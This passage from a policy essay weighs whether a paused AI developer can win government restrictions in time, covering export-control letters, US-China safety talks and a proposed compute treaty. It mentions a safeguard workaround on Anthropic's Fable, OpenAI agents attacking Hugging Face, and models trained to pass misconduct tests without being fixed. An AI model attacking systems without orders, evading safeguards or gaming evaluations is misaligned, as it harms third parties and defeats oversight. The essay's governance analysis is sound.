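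Officials will be wary of a bill that a company wrote, as the reaction to Anthropic's October draft showed. The developer can pay for the legal work without controlling it if it asks former regulators and critics of the industry to write competing versions and publishes them all. Each version should name the agency that would act, the test that triggers the rule, the penalty for breaking it and the date it expires. If an incident then makes officials want to act quickly, they can choose among texts that others have already examined.

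## How fast governments can act, and whether a lead of months is enough

Even a well-drafted request fails if no official has the power to grant it before the developer's lead runs out. Governments can move quickly. In June 2026 the American government got Anthropic to shut off two frontier models within hours, and in 2008 Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue in about two weeks. But the European Union needed more than five years to write its AI law and start enforcing it against developers of general-purpose models. Much of the difference comes from whether someone already has the necessary power, and hardly anyone has clear power to slow a model's training.

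In the June essay that accompanied Anthropic's legislative proposal, Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He was encouraged that policymakers had become more open to action, but worried that their first measures were at least a year behind the technology. He also granted that legislatures are often slow for good reasons, since governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily. Within days of the essay, Anthropic was itself subject to a hasty use of government power.

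### Days to weeks

A government can act fastest by making a request. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, 2026. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, twelve days after the planned release. Officials need no special legal power to ask, so a request can cover any subject, including a company's internal research, as the cryptography request did. A company can refuse, but OpenAI had just seen another company face consequences for refusing.

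Two weeks earlier, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a letter barring every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department can use such an "is informed" letter to require a license immediately, without proposing a rule and inviting comments. The department sent Nvidia the same kind of letter on August 26, 2022, requiring a license to sell its best AI chips to China and Russia, and issued general rules six weeks later.

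The letter to Anthropic is also the closest recorded example of a company changing government policy by demonstrating a frontier model, although the company was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, and the model was Anthropic's. Amazon had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks said that this workaround made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that had found a few minor flaws, all of them already known and all of which other public models could find. The two sides were still disputing these facts after the models went offline, and the government could act this fast partly because it didn't have to settle them first.

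The legal basis was shaky too. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about items that might reach foreign military intelligence. But the department had told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the order ended on June 30, after 18 days.

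Regulators with a settled legal mandate have clearer authority to issue emergency orders. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed 157 people. Another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia 132 days before the Ethiopian crash, killing 189 people, and the FAA had responded within nine days by telling pilots how to handle the fault. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had the power and expertise to ground the planes then, but it kept them flying until after the second crash, by which time most other countries had grounded theirs.

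### Months

An executive order takes longer because the president's advisers have to agree on it, and then agencies have to carry it out. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the White House drafted an order under which companies could voluntarily give the government early access to new models. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks had phoned Trump that morning. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

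Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that voluntary measures were the most this administration would accept. On June 2, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, Trump signed a version of the order with a clause stating that it created no mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic. The administration had gone from shelving a voluntary review to imposing a ban in about three weeks, so its response time is hard to predict.

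The June order also shows how long follow-through can take. In early August, two months after the signing and four months after the original warning, the administration reportedly finished the framework for reviewing models but did not publish it. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) notes that the government missed its own deadline.

A department can sometimes use a power it already has. President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information about the training and testing of large models under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. By January 29, 2024, three months later, the department was requiring reports, according to LawAI's legal memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Companies had to tell the government about their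 training runs but could continue them.

### Years

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on April 21, 2021. Lawmakers reached a deal in December 2023, the act came into force in August 2024, and duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Commission could enforce those duties only from August 2, 2026, more than 63 months after the proposal. It can now evaluate such models, order companies to restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them later. A slow process can therefore address a new danger if it is already under way when the danger appears.

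Congress has passed very little AI law. A December 2025 list of federal AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2025) shows one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent. The FRONTIER Act, the most ambitious bill on advanced models, was introduced on July 23, 2026, and was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

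Treaties are usually slower, though the last stage can be quick. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been arguing about nuclear tests since the mid-1950s when they settled the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days in July 1963. It took effect that October.

### Which tools could slow training

| Tool | Example | Time taken | Could it slow training in the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
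| Informal request | Limited launch of GPT-5.6, 2026 | Immediate | Yes, if the company agrees |
| Export-control letter | Nvidia, 2022, and Anthropic, 2026 | Immediate | Indirectly, by keeping foreign staff away from a model |
| Regulator's emergency order | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | 3 days after the second crash | No agency has a comparable power over AI |
| Executive order | Voluntary model reviews, 2026 | 8 weeks to signature | Only by using powers that already exist |
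| Defense Production Act | Reports on training, 2023–24 | 3 months | Reporting could not, and the stronger powers are untested |
| New American law | Bank rescue, 2008 | 15 days, in a crisis | Yes, if it survives in court |
| European law | EU AI Act, 2021–26 | 63 months | No clear power to do so |
| Treaty | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Months, after years of talks | Yes, once countries carry it out |

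Almost every fast tool restricts a model's release or who may use it. The Commerce Department can control the export of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, but an American company that trains a model in the United States for its own American staff exports nothing. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would shut out employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. That would slow training considerably at a company with many foreign researchers, but it would also exclude some of the people best able to fix the problem.

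The American government can slow AI training faster abroad than at home, because export controls can directly cut off another country's chips. Its 2022 letter to Nvidia did this to Chinese developers, at least until Nvidia designed a slightly weaker chip for them.

Lawyers disagree about how much power the Defense Production Act could add. The LawAI memo raises the possibility that the government could give scarce chips only to companies that meet its conditions, or order the rest to put other work ahead of dangerous models. The memo calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law, and no president has used the power to allocate goods since the Cold War. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) doubt that the act even lets the president make companies submit their models for vetting, since Congress wrote it to make industry produce things. The LawAI memo had rejected a similar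 argument against Biden's reporting rule as legally dubious. Both accept that companies can cooperate voluntarily under the act, and LawAI lists agreeing on a pace for training runs as one possibility. But Congress has to keep renewing the act, and the extension described in a later LawAI commentary ran only through September 2026, so a developer would have to check that the act still allows this.

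According to the memo, existing powers are not enough to set up a full system for licensing the creation of models. A new law could create one, but companies could challenge it in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines three possible grounds: free speech, the rules that agencies must follow, and the constitutional right to fair procedure. If a court suspended the law while it heard the case, the delay could easily use up a six-month lead.

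The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). But Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the department could issue such an order only after a deployed model had caused catastrophic harm, so it could not issue one for a model still in training.

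The FRONTIER Act covers development as well as deployment. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the government could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer could demand a quick hearing at which officials would have to justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. If the act became law, this process would be the only way any federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. The government would have a sounder emergency power, but it probably could no longer improvise restrictions through export letters.

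The EU AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has no clear power to stop training. In May 2026, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment that would let the government turn off data centers as well as AI models in an emergency, Computer Weekly reported. That power would cover training, which happens in data centers, but few of the largest training runs take place in Britain.

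### Unpublicized reviews by the NSA

The US government may already be slowing models in secret. VandeHei reported on December 6 that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. According to him, the administration has also "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, officials can secretly delay a frontier model within weeks, without a new law.

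His report names no model, company, date or source for this claim, and gives no legal basis. The claim has not yet been independently confirmed. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) repeated it half an hour later but credited Axios, so it adds no evidence.

Some public facts make it plausible that the NSA carries out such reviews. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency was taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing program, though its deputy director did not name the companies taking part. The draft executive order had already assigned the NSA to set the classified threshold for which models count. None of this confirms that the agency has turned a model back.

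The word "several" may also cover cases that are already public. The government held Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 back from wide release that summer, which would make three. Government reviews have probably delayed some releases, and there may have been more such delays than anyone has disclosed. But VandeHei does not describe the government stopping a training run.

A paused developer could ask officials to use these reviews to hold back a rival's model while they consider the developer's evidence. The rival might comply, but the developer would not know what standard the agency applies, legislators could not cite a secret decision as a precedent, and the rival could keep training and using its model internally. War on the Rocks criticized this approach in July for combining blunt tools with closed-door pressure, and proposed an agency with a legal mandate to review models and order proportionate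 emergency measures.

### What the fast cases had in common

The 2008 bank rescue is the best evidence that Congress can pass a major law within a developer's lead. On September 18, three days after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve told congressional leaders that the financial system might collapse. The Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft within two days. The House rejected an expanded bill on September 29, and the stock market fell by more points than on any previous day. The Senate passed a revised version on October 1. The House passed it on October 3, and President Bush signed it that day, 15 days after the briefing.

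Anyone with a retirement account could see the harm. Two Treasury officials had written an emergency plan in April, "Break the Glass", that covered buying bad assets from banks, so a remedy was ready. The Treasury was an obvious choice to run the program. The same three conditions held when the 737 MAX was grounded. A second crash had made the harm visible, grounding was a standard remedy, and an agency was in charge of it.

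But the first 737 crash had all three as well, and the FAA did not ground the plane. Visible harm also played little part in the letters to Nvidia and Anthropic. In those cases a department already had the power to act, or was at least willing to claim it, and most of the immediate burden fell on one company. Officials seem to need visible harm mainly when they have to get the power from a legislature, or when using it will disrupt a whole industry.

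OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face is a more relevant test of how fast governments can act on AI. Two days later, the two representatives behind the AI Kill Switch Act had a legal text ready. But no agency was in charge of rogue AI agents, and the attack had done little economic damage. In 2008, legislators could see what further delay would cost as the market fell each day. A developer that had paused before any disaster could show them test results and a forecast, which is closer to what the FAA had in December 2018.

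People also remember these cases because governments acted fast, so the cases say little about how often a warning gets a quick answer.

### A six-month pause in numbers

An illustrative calculation can show how badly a lead of months fits the usual pace of government. Suppose officials have the same chance of acting in every month after a warning, and that half of such warnings would get a response within *m* months. The chance of action within *t* months is then

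1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

| Median response time | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 9 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 75% | 88% | 94% |
| 12 months | 16% | 29% | 41% | 50% |
| 18 months | 11% | 21% | 29% | 37% |

If the median time for a government to act is 12 months, a developer that pauses for six months and begins its briefings on the first day has a 29% chance of seeing the government act before the pause ends. Starting the briefings six months before the pause gives officials 12 months and raises the chance to 50%. A narrow request that officials can grant under existing powers might have a median of three months, which would mean a 75% chance of action within six.

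Twelve months may be too optimistic for a broad request. Among the seven historical warnings, from the atomic bomb to computer networks, the median time to a major measure was 18 months, if Bohr's failure counts as a measure that never came. In the 18-month row, the chance for a six-month pause is 21%. Even that may be too high, because the seven include few of the warnings that governments ignored.

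Assuming a constant monthly chance also fits a letter better than a law. Congress has to draft a bill, hold hearings and vote, which it almost never does within a few weeks outside a crisis. Suppose a law has no chance of passing for four months and a constant monthly chance afterward, with the median still at 12 months. The chance of it passing within a six-month pause then falls from 29% to 16%, while the chance over twelve months stays at 50%. An early start is therefore worth more when the process has a slow first stage.

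The chance of action is only part of the sum. What the developer wants is extra time before anyone builds more dangerous models, and a rough estimate of that is

chance of action × months of slowdown × share of rivals bound.

With a 29% chance, a 12-month slowdown and half the rivals bound by it, the result is about 1.8 months. The next table changes one assumption at a time. The shortest slowdown, four months, is about what a 60-day waiting period achieved in Gould and Bostock's model, and the longest, two years, is within the range Greenblatt gave for action by the American government.

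| Assumption | Low value | Expected delay | High value | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of action during the pause | 16% | 1.0 months | 50% | 3.0 months |
| Length of the slowdown | 4 months | 0.6 months | 24 months | 3.5 months |
| Share of rivals bound | 25% | 0.9 months | 100% | 3.5 months |

Across these ranges, the length of the delay affects the result most, changing it sixfold, compared with fourfold for the share of rivals delayed and about threefold for the chance of action. The ranges are guesses, and someone more certain of the length than of the politics would rank the factors differently. Even so, officials' willingness to grant a request is not enough reason to choose it. A narrow measure with a 75% chance of adoption that would delay half the rivals by two months has an expected delay of 0.75 months. A halt to one line of research, like the one in cryptography,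 may not delay general progress at all, so its expected delay is close to zero however likely officials are to agree to it.

The formula overstates the benefit of rules that leave out a strong competitor. Suppose a rule binds every developer except one, which is three months behind the leader. After three months that developer catches up and begins to move ahead, so the rule slows development by about three months whether it lasts one year or two. At a 29% chance of action, the expected benefit is 0.9 months. If the same 12-month rule also bound that developer, the expected benefit would be 3.5 months. In this example, whether the rule binds every close rival matters more than any other assumption in the calculation. Including the last one multiplies the benefit by four, while briefing officials six months earlier multiplies it by 1.7.

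### What preparation can add

In this calculation, starting to brief officials six months earlier raises the chance of action as much as pausing for six months longer. The developer also gives up far less by briefing early, because it can keep training while it talks to officials and save its whole lead for the pause.

However, the months before a pause are probably worth less than the months during it, because officials have not yet seen the company give anything up and the most alarming model may not exist yet. If each early month counts for half, six of them are equivalent to three months of briefing during the pause, and the chance of action rises from 29% to 41% instead of 50%. Sacks stopped the May signing with one phone call, and starting early would give industry opponents six months' notice, in which they could do much more.

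A second kind of preparation is to create the power in advance, so that officials can later use it as quickly as the Commerce Department used its letters. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that a government should build its capacity to regulate AI before it knows exactly what to regulate, because institutions take a long time to build. They recommend powers to gather information, protection for whistleblowers, capacity to test models, and legal definitions that an agency can update faster than Congress can amend a law. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers some money and companies very little, which should make them easier to pass than a slowdown.

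None of those measures would itself let an official stop a training run. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Congress has added that power by the time a developer pauses, and that the median response time would then be 3 months instead of 12. The overall chance of action within a six-month pause becomes 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 29%, or about 43%. The gain is roughly the same as from early briefing, and the developer could try for both.

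There is therefore a good case for starting well before the pause, though a six-month lead would still be tight. Early briefing adds between 0.7 and 1.2 months to the expected delay of 1.8 months in the main example. With a 12-month median, the developer would still have at best an even chance of any government action before its six months ran out.

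## Reaching rival states

Even if Washington acts before a developer's lead runs out, companies outside America's reach can keep training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Estimates from 2026 are similar. In July the AI Security Institute put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and in December an unnamed Reuters source cited estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by 90 days.

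Three to seven months is a reasonable range to work with, but these figures are rough. The institute compared released models, while the leading companies already use better ones internally. Its comparison also predates GPT-6 Astra, which was far better at hacking than its predecessor, so the gap may have grown. In addition, not all open-weight models are Chinese, and some Chinese developers may not publish their best models.

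### What America could gain by slowing alone

If a rival is *L* months behind and keeps its usual pace while American developers slow to a fraction *s* of theirs, the rival catches up after *L* / (1 − *s*) months.

| American lead | Complete halt | Half pace | Three-quarters pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

A slowdown by America alone, whatever form it takes, delays more dangerous models by about the length of the American lead. Slowing more gently makes the lead last longer but does not lengthen the delay. With a six-month lead, American developers working at half pace make six months of progress in a year, which leaves them six months behind where they would have been. At three-quarters pace, they make 18 months of progress in 24, which is also a six-month delay. Once the lead is gone, either the Americans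 speed up again or the rival's progress determines when more dangerous models arrive.

China may also slow down. Its developers learn from American models and publications, and would have less to learn from if American progress stopped. Export controls on chips hold them back too. If China moved at half its usual pace, the United States could halt completely for a year before losing a six-month lead. If the lead were only three months, China would have to slow to a quarter of its usual pace for the halt to last that long. Chinese progress could instead speed up if American researchers went to work abroad.

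Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer would need a couple of years to catch up if the two countries agreed to pause, compared with six months if only the United States paused.

### Getting the evidence to Beijing

An American developer would need its own government's permission to show a frontier model to Chinese officials. After the export-control letter to Anthropic in June, a company that arranged a demonstration in Beijing on its own would take a serious legal risk. The officials would also be suspicious. According to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), each country sees the other as the problem.

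In a joint briefing, American and Chinese officials would watch the same demonstration. It would reveal how capable the American model is, and a skilled observer of a hacking test might also learn which kinds of weakness the model is good at finding. Chinese officials would have reason to wonder why the side that was ahead wanted everyone to stop. A freeze would leave China in second place, and the Americans would have chosen both the test and the timing.

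Giving Chinese experts the test to run on Chinese models would be more convincing, because they would see the result themselves and not have to rely on an American company's word. Tests of misconduct are best suited to this. A set of scenarios in which a model may disobey its operator reveals little, although a developer could train a model to pass them without fixing the fault. A test of weapons skill is riskier to share because someone could use it to train a model in that skill. The experts might still suspect that the Americans had picked scenarios in which Chinese models do badly, or that they wanted the results as intelligence. Letting the experts change the scenarios and keep the results would address both concerns, but the Americans would never learn what the experts found.

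Scientists have already agreed on limits that their governments have not. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The signers included two Turing Award winners, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio. Such meetings are a good place to explain a test informally, but a scientist who knows how a developer trains its models can easily reveal too much. Governments know this and may treat the scientists as spies, as happened to Bohr.

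Governments can also accuse each other of bad faith after their experts have agreed. In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva and agreed that a network of 160 to 170 land stations could police a ban on nuclear tests. A few months later, the Americans presented new measurements suggesting that underground explosions were harder to detect than the experts had assumed. Soviet negotiators saw this as an attempt to back out and at first refused to discuss the measurements. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests. A developer could expect similar suspicion if it presented alarming results just as Chinese models were catching up.

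Direct contact between governments reveals what each knows about the other. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials recommend safety talks because such talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but officials in Beijing can also read it.

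A pause by the leading American developer would ease some of this suspicion, since China could see the company give something up. But it would also give China a reason to wait, because the gap would narrow every month that the developer paused and China did not. In the short run, China would do best by expressing interest and agreeing to nothing. The developer could weaken this incentive by saying in advance when its pause will end if no one joins it.

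### Contacts since the state visit

The two governments have a narrow channel for such evidence. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. A commentary that month from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The first talks took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

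Expectations for Xi's visit to Washington later that month were low. Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But by the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the Chinese announcement. The official texts, both in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses "SI" (super intelligence) wherever the Chinese one uses "AI".

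On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to a Reuters report that ChinaTechNews.com carried as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange is the nearest thing to an opening for a paused developer, because it could include a test that Chinese experts run themselves. The incident channel is less useful because it is for events that have already happened, while a paused developer would mostly have test results and a forecast. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

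Neither side has promised to slow down, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states this explicitly about the dialogue. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favored at least minimum guardrails but had not defined them, and said the same day that he opposed strong regulation, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

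Xi's phrase sets no limit on how fast capabilities may advance. But a model that attacks strangers without orders is plainly not under human control, whichever country built it. Misconduct is therefore probably a better subject than capabilities for a first exchange, as it was for persuading Washington.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the détente. If an American proposes a joint slowdown in the same week, a Chinese official may see it as a second attempt to slow China's AI development.

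### What a binding limit would need

Promises to keep AI under human control carry little weight because nobody can check them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relies on things inspectors can count. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed maximum, and the bill Anthropic drafted in October would have covered only models above 10²⁵.

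To enforce the limits, the countries in the agreement would need to know where the chips are. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore carry out a run that should have been monitored, but a banned one would be very slow.

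Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips by combining sales records, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. New chips should be easier to track because few companies can make advanced ones. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored sites, to tell whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do part of this work. The United States and China would also each run their own checks, since neither would rely solely on a shared inspectorate. Checking one company's pause would require much less than this, because the company would have invited the auditors in.

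The hardest part of the agreement to design is the response to a breach. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. They could sanction a smaller country that refused to join, and Scher and colleagues expect that a sufficiently worried coalition could suppress AI development outside the agreement. But no one could overrule the two founders. If one of them cheated, the other's surest response would be to resume training, and the threat of this deters cheating only if inspectors would detect it before the cheater got far ahead. A country that trains in secret for eight months may gain more than the United States' entire current lead.

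A less demanding first step is to build the means of stopping before anyone agrees to stop. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call this an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery for restricting dangerous AI development when governments decide to. They call its use a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI until developers can justify confidence that it is safe to resume. They think people who disagree about a Halt should still agree on the Off Switch. The employees who signed the July letter asked for something similar. But the Off Switch would be harder to agree on than it sounds, because most of the intrusion comes with building it. A government that lets foreign inspectors into its data centers takes on much of the political difficulty before any Halt begins.

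### Hidden chips and other objections

Critics doubt that anyone could find all the chips. A thousand H100s would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price and could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. They would need only a megawatt or two of power, little enough for an ordinary factory. Supporters reply that breaking the limit is much easier than overtaking the frontier. The same thousand chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, a scale that some developers had passed by 2025.

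Inspectors also have several ways to catch a secret program. If, for illustration, power records, intelligence and whistleblowers each had a separate 10% chance of exposing it in any month, the program would have a 53% chance of escaping detection by any one of them for six months, but only a 15% chance of escaping all three. A large, competent state could make detection much less likely, and could corrupt more than one source at once. Such verification is probably good enough to stop a secret race to the frontier, but not to catch every banned run.

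Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because inspectors can't count them. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will fit under the 10²⁴ limit in about 4.2 years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and would therefore also ban some research. If the ban slowed the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.3, the same model would take about 17.6 years to fit under the limit.

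But that research can take place on a whiteboard, or in small experiments that look like ordinary work. Enforcing the ban means watching people as well as chips, and in the United States it would face free-speech challenges. METR's finding that more computing power did not explain Anthropic's acceleration makes this objection stronger than it was when Scher and colleagues wrote. Their agreement would last a few years without the research ban and could last much longer with it, but much would then depend on the ban, which is the hardest part to check.

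A joint halt would also delay new medicines and other benefits, and Scher and colleagues add that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They respond that their agreement would leave current applications in use, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. The second argument persuades only people who think the risk is roughly that high or higher. Barnett and Scher's Halt would have greater drawbacks because it covers deploying frontier systems as well as developing them.

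The last objection is that whoever can inspect every large data center and decide which research to forbid could use that power for other ends. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some openings for authoritarian rule, but think the current course creates more. They would also leave small training runs alone, which limits how many people the inspectors would affect. It is less clear what would protect countries other than the United States and China. Those two have good reason to watch each other for cheating, but both might be happy with an arrangement that kept the rest permanently behind.

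### Slow within the lead, or stop together

Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. By that reasoning, democracies can slow down on their own only as far as they can while staying ahead. He supports coordination with China and welcomed the incident hotline, but he wants the United States to maintain export controls in the meantime.

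Barnett and Scher think that trying to stay ahead is itself too dangerous. They compare four courses and rate the risks of each.

| Course | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American government project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
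| Countries slow one another by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and their organization campaigns for a halt. Amodei's plan also fits none of the rows well, because it has much more regulation than the third and, unlike the second, leaves development to companies. The two sides seem to disagree because they differ on whether developers can make advanced AI safe with a little more time. If developers can, the worst outcome is that a dictatorship gets it first. Barnett and Scher believe nobody knows how to make it safe, in which case it hardly matters who builds it.

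Much therefore depends on how much extra time is needed. On current estimates of its lead over China, America would gain only three to seven months by slowing down alone, so most of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would have to come from a slower China. His plan needs Beijing's cooperation too, unless chip controls can slow China enough. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want a halt that could last decades. A two-year agreement would give Amodei the time he asked for, but MIRI would see it as only delaying the race.

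Export controls divide the United States and China more immediately. Amodei argues that they protect the lead that makes any slowdown possible. But they also make Chinese officials suspect that American talk of safety is another way to hold China back. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure, for permitted uses, as a reward to countries that join a slowdown. For China, that could mean selling it advanced chips for data centers that inspectors can enter. This would give Beijing a reason to accept inspections, but the United States would give up part of its lead before it knew whether the inspections worked.

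## How it goes wrong, and when to stop trying

A pause can fail in Washington well before anyone inspects a data center in China. Officials may want the model for themselves, or restrict only the company that warned them. Rivals may learn something useful from the warning. If a year then passes without a serious incident, people may ignore the next warning. If officials take too long to act, the developer loses its lead without getting a rule.

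### When the government wants the model

In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on contracts that let it use any AI model it bought "for any lawful purpose". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which also kept defense contractors from using its models on government work.

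In June the government gained more influence over the models. To end the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic offered it expanded early access, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to work with officials on releases of "future models" (letter quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*). Early access helps with testing, but it also lets an intelligence agency try a model before almost anyone else.

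A warning might make a government speed up. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how safety might vary with how "awake" the American government is to artificial general intelligence. A government that has barely noticed may still slow AI because voters fear for their jobs, and one that fully understands the danger may try to stop it. The worst case is in between, when officials understand that AI could give one country a decisive advantage but see China, rather than the AI, as the threat. Some people hope to persuade such officials that racing is bad for national security. The essay calls this strategy fragile because it fails if officials believe they can protect their own data centers and win.

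The author concedes that "awake" is a confused idea that combines several things into one scale, and nobody can measure where a government stands on it. But a developer can notice whom officials name as the threat. Other bad signs are officials asking when they can have the model, the defense department taking over from the civilian evaluators, or someone proposing to classify the results. Before the first briefing, the developer should decide which uses it will refuse and get its board to agree, since Anthropic lost a customer by refusing. It should also ask for a written agreement that early access is for testing only.

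A government takeover might still slow development, because a single national project with a secure lead could go slowly without being overtaken. This is roughly Greenblatt's Plan B. But the developer would no longer have any say in the pace. In the summer of 1946, while American diplomats were proposing international control of atomic energy at the United Nations, Congress passed a law that gave a federal commission ownership of the material for bombs. The proposal failed, and the commission went on building bombs.

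### When officials restrict only one company

The June order applied only to Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale without such controls, although Anthropic said the workaround Amazon had found would unlock similar abilities in that model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself, because a government will eventually believe a company that describes its "product as a munition in every press release".

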